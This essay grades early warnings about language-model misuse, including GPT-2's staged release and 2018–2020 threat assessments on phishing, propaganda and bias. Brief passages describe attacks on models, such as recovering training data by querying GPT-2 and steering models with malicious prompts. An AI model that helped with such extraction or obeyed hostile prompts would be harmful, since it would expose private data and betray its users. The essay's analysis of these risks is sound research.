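# Early warnings about language models, graded against the harms that followed

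## GPT-2, GPT-3 and the warnings that came with them

A language model is a program trained to predict text, which also enables it to write text. Between 2018 and 2020 these programs improved quickly, and AI laboratories and outside researchers published warnings that people would misuse them, for example to produce fake news and spam. Two models from OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, were central to both the progress and the warnings. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and held back the full version for nine months because it worried about misuse. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, followed in 2020.

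### What the two models could do

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a huge collection of human writing, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the word that actually came next more probable. The number of parameters is the usual rough measure of a model's size.

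GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. According to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the OpenAI post that announced it, the model was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could do a little translation and question answering without being trained for either, but less well than specialised systems. It scored 70.7% on a test that requires common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%.

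GPT-2 caught attention for its prose. Given a sentence or two, it carried on in the same style, sometimes for a page or more. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) opened with a sample in which Russia declares war on the United States after Donald Trump accidentally fires a missile. OpenAI got a reasonable sample from about half of its attempts on subjects that are common on the web, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical subjects. The typical failures OpenAI listed included repetition, sudden changes of subject and mistakes about how the physical world works, such as "fires happening under water".

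GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and, like earlier models, predicted the next word. The main change was that it was easier to adapt to new tasks. To get an earlier model to do a particular task well, a programmer usually had to fine-tune it, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a user could often get a usable answer from GPT-3 by typing a few examples before the question, with no further training. This matters for misuse because typing examples takes much less skill than training a model.

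GPT-3's results were uneven. Given examples, it added two-digit numbers without a mistake, but got about 80% of three-digit sums right and only 9–10% of five-digit ones. It could not reliably spell a word backwards, had trouble with questions like "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?", and began to contradict itself over long passages.

Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines from a news site, had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each, and asked around 80 Americans whether a person or a machine had written each article. The readers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Readers were right 86% of the time when the articles came from a deliberately bad model. A second test with articles of about 500 words also gave 52%. So by mid-2020 a machine could write a short news story that most readers could not tell from a real one, although it had no access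 to the facts of the event and was liable to invent them.

### The order of release

| Date | What OpenAI made available | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2, smallest version (124 million parameters) | The three larger versions, the training data and the training code |
| May 2019 | 355 million version | The two largest versions, except to research partners |
| August 2019 | 774 million version | The full model, except to research partners |
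| November 2019 | Full GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | No version of GPT-2 |
| June 2020 | Use of GPT-3 (175 billion) through an online interface | The GPT-3 model itself |

(OpenAI's first posts put the two smallest versions at 117 and 345 million parameters. The table follows its later report.)

In February OpenAI expected that other researchers would be able to reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what such systems meant. In May it settled on a method it called staged release, in which it would publish smaller versions of a model first and larger ones later, checking for misuse in between. It reasoned that larger versions carry more risk because they produce coherent text more reliably, and that experience with a small version can inform the decision about the next one. OpenAI also judged that many groups could already train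 something like the May model themselves.

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2's release, describes replicators who made different decisions about publishing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible.

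OpenAI released the full model in November, after other developers had published larger ones. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and the August version 6.72. OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to go ahead, since the August version already carried most of whatever risk believable text posed.

OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-3. It published the research paper in May 2020 and in June opened an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends text to OpenAI's computers and gets text back without the customer ever holding the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the API began as a free, two-month private trial, though people often describe it as a paid service from the start. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for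 not publishing the model. Selling access would pay for research. The model was so expensive to run that few organisations outside large companies could have used it. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by cutting a customer off, which no one can do once a model is available for download. The last reason directly addressed the problem with GPT-2, and OpenAI presented it that way.

### "Too dangerous to release"

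OpenAI expressed much less certainty about the danger of releasing GPT-2 than the press did. It withheld the model "due to our concerns about malicious applications", but it called the decision an experiment and added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Jack Clark, its policy director, was similarly tentative in remarks quoted in BetaNews' *Fake news*. He said that the laboratory needed to experiment to learn what the model could do, and that many outsiders were better at imagining malicious uses. *Wired* ran its story as "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and other outlets followed. Most people who remember GPT-2 remember it as those headlines described it, as the AI that was too dangerous to release.

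Looking back in 2019, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not meant journalists to think it knew GPT-2 to be dangerous. OpenAI reportedly wasn't certain the model was safe, and was more concerned about text generators in general than about this one. The article partly blamed OpenAI for the misunderstanding, because it had briefed selected journalists under embargo with an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models. That seems fair. OpenAI did hold the model back on safety grounds, so the headlines got the motive roughly right, but they presented its caution under uncertainty as a finding that the model was dangerous. When the GPT-3 interface opened, ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed 'too dangerous to make public'* applied the phrase "too dangerous" to the new product, seven months after the full GPT-2 became available for anyone to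 download.

OpenAI had not made the prediction the headline implied, so the headline is a poor basis for judging the record. Read as a prediction, it failed within the year, since OpenAI released the model and no visible disaster followed.

Many researchers were annoyed at the time, and within days the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton criticized OpenAI in a blog post. He agreed that software able to fabricate realistic text posed some risk to society, and had thought so since 2015, when he trained a much simpler model to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he considered GPT-2 good work that was only a "science-as-usual step forward", which any of dozens of laboratories might have produced in a month or two, so he questioned what withholding it achieved. He also thought that OpenAI habitually publicized immature work, and that a press campaign was a poor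 way to start a serious discussion of misuse. When a reader replied that OpenAI had itself predicted replication and only wanted to buy time, Lipton answered that trying to address an objection is different from answering it convincingly.

Lipton was right on the main point, that others could build the same thing, but his timing was a little off. In August, six months after the announcement, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. The Brown group published theirs that same month. Part of the delay came from several other groups limiting their own releases, so OpenAI's example may have mattered more than its decision to withhold its own model.

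Opinion was still split in August. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown replicators, said that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because the models themselves were the best tools for detecting the text they produced. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had done little in this case because the work was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent.

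### Capability, adoption and harm

In much of the 2019 argument, people meant different things by "language models are dangerous." The phrase could mean that a model can produce a convincing lie, that people will use it to do so, or that somebody will get hurt as a result. The earlier claims can be true even if the later ones are false.

In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Hugh Zhang argued for publishing GPT-2 by comparing it to Photoshop. Photoshop can make a believable picture of Vladimir Putin riding a bear (capability), and people do use it to make fake pictures (adoption). Harm would mean that a viewer believed a fake picture and suffered for it, or that one decided an election. In Zhang's view, the capability and adoption fully arrived, but the harm mostly did not. Photoshop is easy enough for schoolchildren to use and common enough to have become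 a verb, yet he argued that society came through thirty years of it "relatively unscathed" because everybody knows that pictures can be edited.

That verdict is open to dispute, and a reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, took OpenAI's side. But Zhang's other example, Stalin's retouchers, makes the distinction even clearer. They erased his executed enemies from photographs with far cruder tools than any teenager with a laptop has now, yet they did more damage because their audience didn't know that photographs could be faked. The harm a tool does depends on who uses it and on whom, so it can't be measured by testing the tool alone.

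OpenAI's findings when it released the full GPT-2 showed the same split between worrying capability and little adoption. Readers found the model's text credible, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing and produced synthetic propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), but it had found no code written for the purpose and "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

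The absence of evidence in November 2019 meant rather little, though, because the full model had only just been released. Anyone could try smaller versions on websites such as Talk to Transformer, but Solaiman and colleagues pointed out that training a model or building a tool on one still took technical skill. They had watched public forums, where amateurs talk, and acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminal groups would be much harder to observe. GPT-3 did not change this quickly. By September 2020, according to OpenAI (2020), its interface had drawn tens of thousands of applications for access, which is a lot for a private trial but very few by the standards of the internet.

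As of December 2026, nearly eight years have passed since the GPT-2 announcement, long enough for slow adopters to start using the technology and for police, platforms and researchers to publish what they found. The number of users has also grown beyond anything in the 2019 discussion. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, had 1.2 billion weekly users by early November 2026, its product lead Adam Fry told the newsletter Big Technology (2026). The models behind it are far more capable than GPT-2 or GPT-3. OpenAI's worry in 2019 was about text generators in general, so what people have done with the later models counts as evidence too.

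## What the 2018–2020 documents predicted

Most of the early warnings are in five documents. The earliest, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., February 2018), surveyed how criminals, terrorists and governments might turn AI against people. It has 26 authors and draws on a workshop held in Oxford the year before. OpenAI wrote the next three: the GPT-2 post of February 2019, the release report of November 2019, and the GPT-3 paper of May 2020, which has a section on the model's wider effects. Trend Micro (a cybersecurity company), UNICRI (a United Nations crime institute) and Europol (the European Union's police agency) wrote the last, *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, together later in 2020.

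The authors overlap a good deal. Jack Clark of OpenAI worked on the first four documents. Miles Brundage worked on the first three and joined OpenAI during that period. So four documents that mention phishing are closer to one group repeating itself than to four independent forecasts.

All five documents are threat assessments, written judgements of who could do what harm, how likely it is and how soon. They are not strictly forecasts, as their authors knew. Brundage and colleagues warned that some of their scenarios might not be technically possible within five years, and that others might never happen even if possible.

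### From a sentence to a claim

To check a threat assessment, one has to divide it into claims specific enough to be true or false. For example, a sentence about GPT-3 from Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol contains two claims. The first is that the model's ability to turn a plain description into working code lowers the knowledge a person needs to program. The second is that this "could foster a new generation of 'script kiddies'", people with little skill who attack others with ready-made tools.

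1. *Separate the parts.* That GPT-3 can write code is a capability claim, and the authors treated it as a fact about 2020. That unskilled people will attack others with such code is an adoption claim, and it is the part that looks ahead.
2. *Look for a harm.* The authors mentioned "malicious actions" but did not predict how much damage these would do or to whom, so there is no harm claim to check.
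3. *Find the actor.* People with bad intentions and little technical knowledge.
4. *Find the date.* The sentence has none. It comes from a chapter on future scenarios, which the authors thought could become real in the "not-too-distant future". That is too vague to count as a deadline.
5. *Judge the wording.* "Could" is weak.

The result is claim 23 in the table below. The other rows come from the same procedure. The table leaves out recommendations, which are not predictions, and claims about drones, faked video and cloned voices, which don't involve language models. It also leaves out the 2018 report's short stories, such as one in which tens of millions of people pay a 300-euro ransom to malware called WannaLaugh, because their details are fictional. The report's most confident prediction, that attempts to misuse AI will increase as AI use increases, is omitted because it would be true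 of almost any technology and so could hardly fail.

A claim made in several documents appears once, usually under the earliest. "Weak" wording means "could", "may" or "imagine", "medium" means "expect", "likely" or "suspect", and "strong" means a flat statement. The scenarios in the 2018 report are written in the present tense but count as weak because of the authors' caveat.

| No. | Claim | Source and date | Type | Actor | Time limit | Wording |
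|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tailored phishing becomes more common relative to generic phishing | Brundage and colleagues, Feb 2018 | Adoption | Criminals | Technology by Feb 2023 | Medium ("expect") |
| 2 | Chatbots win victims' trust through long conversations | Brundage and colleagues, Feb 2018 | Adoption | Scammers | Technology by Feb 2023 | Weak ("may") |
| 3 | Criminals and states use AI to automate hacking, including the search for software flaws | Brundage and colleagues, Feb 2018 | Adoption | Criminals, states | Technology by Feb 2023 | Medium ("expect") |
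| 4 | Voters in swing districts receive personalised disinformation | Brundage and colleagues, Feb 2018 | Adoption | Not named | Technology by Feb 2023 | Weak (scenario) |
| 5 | Floods of automated content make real information hard to find | Brundage and colleagues, Feb 2018 | Harm | Not named | Technology by Feb 2023 | Weak (scenario) |
| 6 | States automate surveillance and suppress dissent with it | Brundage and colleagues, Feb 2018 | Harm | States | Technology by Feb 2023 | Weak (scenario) |
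| 7 | An attacker can recover training data by querying a model | Brundage and colleagues, Feb 2018 | Capability | Anyone with access | Already true | Strong ("can in some cases") |
| 8 | People generate misleading news articles | OpenAI, Feb 2019 | Adoption | Not named | None | Weak ("imagine") |
| 9 | People impersonate others online | OpenAI, Feb 2019 | Adoption | Not named | None | Weak ("imagine") |
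| 10 | People automate abusive or faked social media posts | OpenAI, Feb 2019 | Adoption | Not named | None | Weak ("imagine") |
| 11 | People automate spam and phishing | OpenAI, Feb 2019 | Adoption | Not named | None | Weak ("imagine") |
| 12 | Generated text, images, audio and video make disinformation cheaper | OpenAI, Feb 2019 | Capability | Not named | Already under way | Strong ("are reducing") |
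| 13 | Low- and mid-skilled misusers are a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought | Solaiman and colleagues, Nov 2019 | Adoption | Lower two tiers | Near term, undefined | Medium ("indicate") |
| 14 | An easy public interface lets unskilled people misuse models | Solaiman and colleagues, Nov 2019 | Adoption | Low-skilled people | "Eventual" | Strong ("a substantial threat") |
| 15 | Using a language model takes less skill and fewer resources | Solaiman and colleagues, Nov 2019 | Capability | Everyone | "Over time" | Medium ("expect") |
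| 16 | People find machine-written text harder to recognise | Solaiman and colleagues, Nov 2019 | Capability | Not applicable | None | Medium ("likely") |
| 17 | A fine-tuned model writes consistent extremist text | Solaiman and colleagues, Nov 2019 | Capability | Extremists | Already true | Medium ("suggest") |
| 18 | People abuse legal and government processes with generated text | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | Adoption | Not named | None | Weak ("could") |
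| 19 | People cheat with generated academic essays | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | Adoption | Not named | None | Weak ("could") |
| 20 | Malicious groups take more interest once models are consistent and steerable | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | Adoption | All tiers | "Eventually" | Medium ("suspect") |
| 21 | Biased output entrenches stereotypes and demeans people | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | Harm | No misuser | None | Weak ("could") |
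| 22 | Training large models takes a lot of energy | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | Harm | Developers | Already true | Strong (flat statement) |
| 23 | People with little skill attack others with generated code | Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol, 2020 | Adoption | Low-skilled people | None | Weak ("could") |
| 24 | Criminals sell AI-enabled services to other criminals | Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol, 2020 | Adoption | Criminals | "Near future" | Medium ("likely") |

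Fifteen of the 24 claims are about adoption and only four are about harm. The documents mostly predicted what people would do with language models, and seldom how much damage would follow. Half the claims are weakly worded, and only four are strongly worded. Three of those four describe something the documents said was already happening, so claim 14, about easy public interfaces, is the only strong claim about the future.

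Only the first six claims have a calendar date. Brundage and colleagues limited themselves to technology that existed in 2018 or was plausible within five years, so they were committed to the tools being feasible by February 2023, but not to anyone having used them by then. Elsewhere they wrote of a "medium term", beginning five or more years away, in which malicious uses would be widespread and defences would have had time to respond. That suggests they expected wide adoption from about 2023 onwards.

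### Fraud and hacking

The 2018 report's most careful argument is about phishing. A fraudster can cheaply send one generic message to a million people and profit even though almost everyone ignores it. In spear phishing, the fraudster instead studies one person's job, contacts and interests and writes a message that appears to come from a colleague. This works much better, but it takes skilled labour, so attackers save it for valuable targets.

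Brundage and colleagues reasoned that software able to do the research and the writing would weaken this trade-off. More people could attempt spear phishing, perhaps including attackers who don't speak the victim's language. Each attacker could send more messages and target people who previously weren't worth the trouble. A system already built by researchers at the security company ZeroFox gave some evidence that this was feasible. It wrote tweets tailored to each target's interests, and many of the targets clicked on the links.

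However, they expected these changes only "absent the development of adequate defenses", and they cited spam filters as an automated defence that already worked well. If tailored phishing had stayed rare, they could have attributed that to the filters rather than to an error in their prediction.

Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol applied similar economic reasoning to longer scams, in which the fraudster spends days persuading a victim by email. Labour is the main cost, and much of it is spent on people who never pay. They suggested that a program could handle the first three exchanges and pass only the most gullible victims to the fraudster, much as a company automates the first level of its technical support. They also thought GPT-3 could write phishing messages in less common languages and might, from a few samples, imitate a chief executive's writing style well enough to fool the company's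 own staff. This detail makes OpenAI's brief warning about using models to "impersonate others online" (claim 9) much easier to check.

The hacking examples in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) involved other kinds of AI than language models, such as programs that learn by trial and error to disguise malware and neural networks that help search software for flaws. Language models entered the discussion of code later, at first as a benefit. The release report by Solaiman and colleagues listed code completion among GPT-2's good uses, citing Deep TabNine, a tool trained on about two million files of public code. The GPT-3 paper also listed code completion as a benefit. It named six misuses (misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and the invention of cover stories for scams), but did not include writing malicious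 code. A few months later, a security company and two crime-fighting bodies described the same ability as a great help to unskilled attackers.

There was very little known misuse when these claims were made. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62% of people surveyed at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within a year. In 2020 Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol searched for malicious files built with the common machine learning frameworks and for malware that connected to the AI services of large cloud companies, and found neither. They thought cost and the risk of exposure might explain why malware authors avoided the cloud services.

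The products that criminals advertised in 2020 were less ambitious. The same study found a program that solved CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, on sale for 4,000 rubles (about $54) a week. Another product simulated Spotify listeners with plausibly human taste in music, to earn royalties for whoever owned the songs.

### Propaganda and surveillance

The documents predicted that AI would aid disinformation mainly by making it cheaper. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-2 post that generators of text, images, audio and video were together lowering the cost of fake content and disinformation campaigns, and that the public would need to become more sceptical of text it found online. The 2018 report added that a campaign could in principle choose a message for each voter, because public social media profiles already revealed a fair amount about people's personalities.

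Brundage and colleagues also described denial-of-information attacks, in which bots fill a channel with false or distracting material until people can't find the information they want. The attack works even if nobody believes the material, so a test of whether readers trust machine-written text would not measure the risk.

The 2018 report was cautious about effects and did not predict that AI would swing elections. Political bots were already common, but the report found it unclear how far they shaped public opinion, and it noted that propaganda had never needed AI to work.

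The surveillance prediction is less clearly about language models. The 2018 report mostly discussed software that analyses pictures and sound, or maps who knows whom to find the leaders of a protest. Its argument was again about labour. Many authoritarian governments already collected data on most of their citizens but couldn't afford enough people to go through it. One of the report's stories does involve text. In it, a prediction system flags a man to the police after he posts angry rants about corruption and orders some smoke bombs. Claim 6 is in the table because language models can read such posts too, but a grader could reasonably remove it on the grounds that it belongs to a different technology.

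Several groups expected software to help spot machine-written text. In 2019 Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that writes fake news to fit a given headline and author. Solaiman and colleagues reported that Grover recognised its own kind of text 92% of the time, which Grover's makers took as a reason to publish such models. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this reasoning, because its best detector, which caught about 95% of the full GPT-2's output, was a model designed for analysing text that can't write articles.

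Solaiman and colleagues didn't expect detection to keep working. A detector couldn't identify a perfect imitation of human writing, so they advised platforms to watch other signals, such as how fast an account writes or how many accounts share an internet address. They said the education system might have to do the same. That is about as close as the 2019 report comes to mentioning the essay cheating that OpenAI listed a few months later.

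### Who would misuse the models, and when

The release report sorts potential misusers into three tiers by skill and resources:

- People with little skill, who may have an ideological motive or may just be curious.
- People who can program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a spam tool.
- Well-resourced groups with long-term aims, such as state-backed hackers. Security people call them advanced persistent threats.

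Solaiman and colleagues thought well-resourced groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2. They knew that several governments had experimented with language models. OpenAI monitored public forums for signs of the other two tiers. Discussion of misuse there seemed to follow news coverage. It had declined by May 2019, and the participants showed little understanding of the technology.

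This is the basis for claim 13, that these groups were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought. The paper also gave a technical reason, which was that it was still hard to make GPT-2 produce convincing messages consistently without a person checking them. But if people wanted synthetic text in bulk, that difficulty could give somebody a reason to build a simple public interface that supplied it. The paper compared such an interface to LOIC, an easy-to-use tool for flooding websites with traffic that had let unskilled people cause trouble. It called the threat substantial but its timing unpredictable. Seven months after the paper appeared, OpenAI opened its own interface to GPT-3.

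In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and trolls soon had it posting offensive messages. GPT-2 didn't learn from its users in this way, but Solaiman and colleagues thought it was more exposed to malicious prompts, where a user steers the model by choosing what text to give it. They also warned that future products would have to be designed with such prompts in mind.

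In May 2020 OpenAI's researchers still considered the threat from less skilled groups "not immediate". The GPT-3 paper explains why with the example of a disinformation bot that writes sensible posts 99% of the time and nonsense the other 1%. The bot saves labour, but its operator still has to pay someone to read everything and catch the nonsense, which limits how far the operation can grow. OpenAI had also consulted professional threat analysts, who saw no sign that state-backed groups had changed their methods since GPT-2. The analysts thought language models might not be worth much investment yet, because nobody had shown that the models beat existing methods of producing text and because ways of controlling their content were immature.

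Claims 13 and 20 therefore belong together. OpenAI expected little misuse while models were unreliable and more once they became consistent and steerable. That reasoning is quite specific about what would have to change, but the timing is vague, because "eventually" could mean two years or twenty.

The release report also names four trends to watch. Solaiman and colleagues expected language models to spread to phones and other personal devices, to become easier to control, and to come with tools that need less expertise. One of their examples of better control was CTRL, a 2019 Salesforce model whose users add a code to set the kind of text it writes, such as a news story or a product review. Salesforce published CTRL with an analysis of its possible effects on society. The fourth trend was more risk analysis, but here the report mostly described work that researchers still had to do, such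 as finding a way to compare how easily two models can be misused.

The release report predicted that better tools would narrow the gap between unskilled and skilled attackers without closing it. This may be the report's most useful point for judging later events, because it concerns uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they already had.

### Bias, extremist text, training data and energy

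Some of the warnings were about harm that could occur without anyone misusing the model. A language model learns from what people have written, including their prejudices, and may repeat those prejudices to a user who didn't ask for them. OpenAI listed "biased" language, along with deceptive and abusive language, among its reasons for withholding GPT-2. For the release report, Solaiman and colleagues gave the model short openings such as "The criminal was", collected at least 100 continuations of each and sorted them by hand. In most continuations of that opening, the criminal was a man. The GPT-3 paper reports a broader test of 388 occupations. For 83% of them, GPT-3 was more likely to continue with a word for a man than with one for a woman.

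These tests show that the models had absorbed stereotypes, but not that people suffer as a result, which is claim 21. On that claim, OpenAI's researchers wrote only that bias "could harm people in the relevant groups".

Warnings about extremist text were claims about what models could do, and it was obvious who might misuse them. The Middlebury researchers who trained GPT-2 on extremist writing found that it picked up the nuances of an ideology fairly quickly. This training also made the output much harder for the detector Grover to catch. But Grover almost never mistook human writing for machine text, so an investigator had good grounds for suspicion if it flagged even one or two per cent of a network's posts. Two of the Middlebury researchers, Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, published a further paper on extremist text in 2020.

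In an appendix to the 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues warned that a company offering a model to the public may also expose the data used to train it. An attacker can sometimes query the model to recover pieces of that data, or to work out whether a particular record was in it. Adding random noise during training can protect people's privacy, but it usually reduces performance somewhat. The warning was about machine learning in general. In December 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that the problem applied to language models by extracting passages of training text from GPT-2.

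OpenAI was fairly unconcerned about energy use. Training GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day), compared with tens for a model of GPT-2's size. But the GPT-3 paper estimates that generating 100 pages of text takes about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents' worth of energy, and argues that the energy used in training should be spread over everything the model is later used for. This is a sensible way to account for the energy used per page, but the total also depends on how many pages people generate, which the paper doesn't estimate.

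*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is a borderline case because it was written in 2020 but published in 2021. It has no row of its own, and its warnings about bias and energy fall under claims 21 and 22.

### What the authors left out on purpose

Brundage and colleagues considered only cases in which somebody deliberately uses AI, or tampers with it, to undermine other people's security. That rules out a lot:

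- Unintended harm, with algorithmic bias as their example.
- Mass unemployment and other indirect effects of AI on society.
- Harm from competition between parties who mean no harm, such as companies that cut corners on safety to stay ahead of each other.
- The concentration of data and power in a few companies or governments.

The report called the indirect and competitive threats "real, important, and urgent", and some people at the Oxford workshop considered concentrated power the biggest danger. It left these threats to others because researchers had paid less attention to deliberate misuse. It would be unfair to mark the report down for failing to predict job losses, but a reader who relied on it alone would have been unprepared for them.

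The 2018 report mentions biological weapons only as a comparison, as one of several fields with both peaceful and military uses whose rules AI researchers might learn from. It neither predicts that AI would help someone make such a weapon nor lists that possibility among the topics it excludes.

The later documents define their scope less strictly. OpenAI listed four misuses of GPT-2 and allowed for "other applications we can't yet anticipate", which is honest but can't be graded. In the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI's researchers described the model's wider effects as numerous but concentrated on deliberate misuse and bias, with a short passage on energy. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol wrote about crime, covering both criminals who use AI and criminals who attack other people's AI systems.

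The documents mostly list ordinary people's conversations with chatbots, whether for help or company, among the benefits. The GPT-2 post includes "more capable dialogue agents" in its list of good uses. Solaiman and colleagues put chatbots under entertainment, beside games. They also listed a system that answers medical questions, but cautioned that bias matters more in a field like medicine and that the developer meant the system only as a proof of concept.

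## How to grade a warning that gave no probability or date

Nobody appears to have published a systematic grading of the 2018–2020 warnings. The closest thing is a review by Jack Clark, who worked on four of the five documents and revisited the GPT-2 post five years later. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that "everything we listed here happened", though mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and with less significant effects than OpenAI had expected. He also admitted that OpenAI hadn't listed what he thought was the most disruptive use of language models so far, which was churning out low-grade content to make money online.

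Clark thought OpenAI had wrongly assumed that misusers would be as skilled and well funded as itself, when misuse actually grew once products like ChatGPT made the models very easy to use. That is a little unfair to his colleagues, since the November 2019 release report had warned about easy public interfaces (claim 14). The bigger problem is that his review doesn't define what counts as a harm having happened. Claim 9 was almost bound to come true if a handful of people using a model to impersonate others is enough, but it needs a lot more evidence if the harm has to include measurable losses.

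### A forecast that people did grade

In August 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about where AI was heading. Collier (2026) went through it with him in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

He did well on the technology. He expected that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before answering, which is roughly what happened. He foresaw American limits on chip exports to China, although he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He underestimated chatbot use, expecting hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026. He was wrong that new chip factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024.

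His other big miss is the one closest to the early warnings about language models. He had predicted a vast increase in AI propaganda, with political groups splitting off into separate versions of the internet by 2026. He first graded this prediction a failure, telling Collier that he had "basically missed this". Later in the same conversation he was less sure. The people who run bot farms don't publish their results, so he thought the effect might be as big as he had predicted without anyone noticing, or might be close to nothing.

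Kokotajlo also said that his claims about chip factories weren't quantitative enough to judge properly. He and his co-authors put more numbers into *AI 2027*, a later scenario, which made it much easier to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) calculates that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a story without numbers, and readers tend to be generous with a story that got the big things right. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing AI 2027* says of the 2021 essay, "He got it all right", then immediately lists things it got wrong.

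### Rules and deadlines

A resolution rule specifies in advance what evidence will show whether a claim came true. For a capability claim, a published test or demonstration is enough. An adoption claim requires a report that people outside research used a model in the way the warning described, on real targets. The report must come from someone with direct evidence, such as the police, a court or the company that supplied the model. A harm claim requires an identified victim or a measured loss, plus some reason to think the damage would have been smaller without the model.

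Some claims need more than examples. Claim 1 is that tailored phishing becomes more common relative to generic phishing, and individual cases, however many, can't show what share of phishing is tailored.

Every rule also needs a time limit, and even the most precise of the early documents has one that is open to dispute. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues set a five-year horizon, which gives a limit of February 2023. But in a University of Cambridge press release about the report, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described the report as imagining "the next five to ten years".

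The choice between a five-year and a ten-year limit matters because ChatGPT came out less than three months before the five-year limit ended in February 2023. If the first tool able to do what a claim describes appeared in 2024, the claim came true late under the five-year limit but on time under the ten-year limit. If no such tool exists in December 2026, the claim has failed under the five-year limit but remains open until February 2028 under the ten-year limit.

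The report's text carries more weight than one co-author's remark to the press, so the deadline for claims 1 to 6 is February 2023. As the authors intended, this is the deadline for the technology to exist. If a working tool existed by then, its use up to the end of 2026 still counts as on time. A stricter grader could require the use itself by February 2023 and would mark more of these claims as late.

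Most of the other claims have no date. Five years from publication is a reasonable default, since it is the only explicit horizon in the five documents and much the same people wrote most of them. The use or harm itself must occur within that time. This is generous, because Clark recalled that OpenAI had seen the misuses of GPT-2 as "imminent". The limit doesn't apply to claims that something was already true in 2019, which must have been true then, or to claims that something will happen "eventually" or "over time", which have no deadline.

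Every claim then gets one of five grades:

| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | The evidence meets the resolution rule within the time limit |
| Borne out late | The evidence meets the rule, but only after the limit |
| Partly borne out | Part of the claim came true, or all of it on a clearly smaller scale |
| Not borne out | The limit has passed, somebody was in a position to notice the event, and it didn't happen |
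| Cannot be judged | The claim is too vague for a rule, or no available source could settle it |

### Checking one grader against another

Ideally, two people grade every claim without seeing each other's answers. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that people classify the same kinds of AI incident differently depending on their background and understanding.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of claims on which the two graders match, but some matches happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

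κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of claims on which the graders agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one uses each grade. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two graders agree on 18 of the 24 claims, or 75%, and each uses all five grades about equally often. They would agree on 20% by chance, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 0.69, which is good. Now suppose two other graders each call 22 claims "borne out" and two "not borne out", but disagree about which two were not. They agree on 20 of 24 claims, or 83%. They would agree on 85% by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. The second pair agrees more often than the first, but only because both graders call nearly every claim "borne out".

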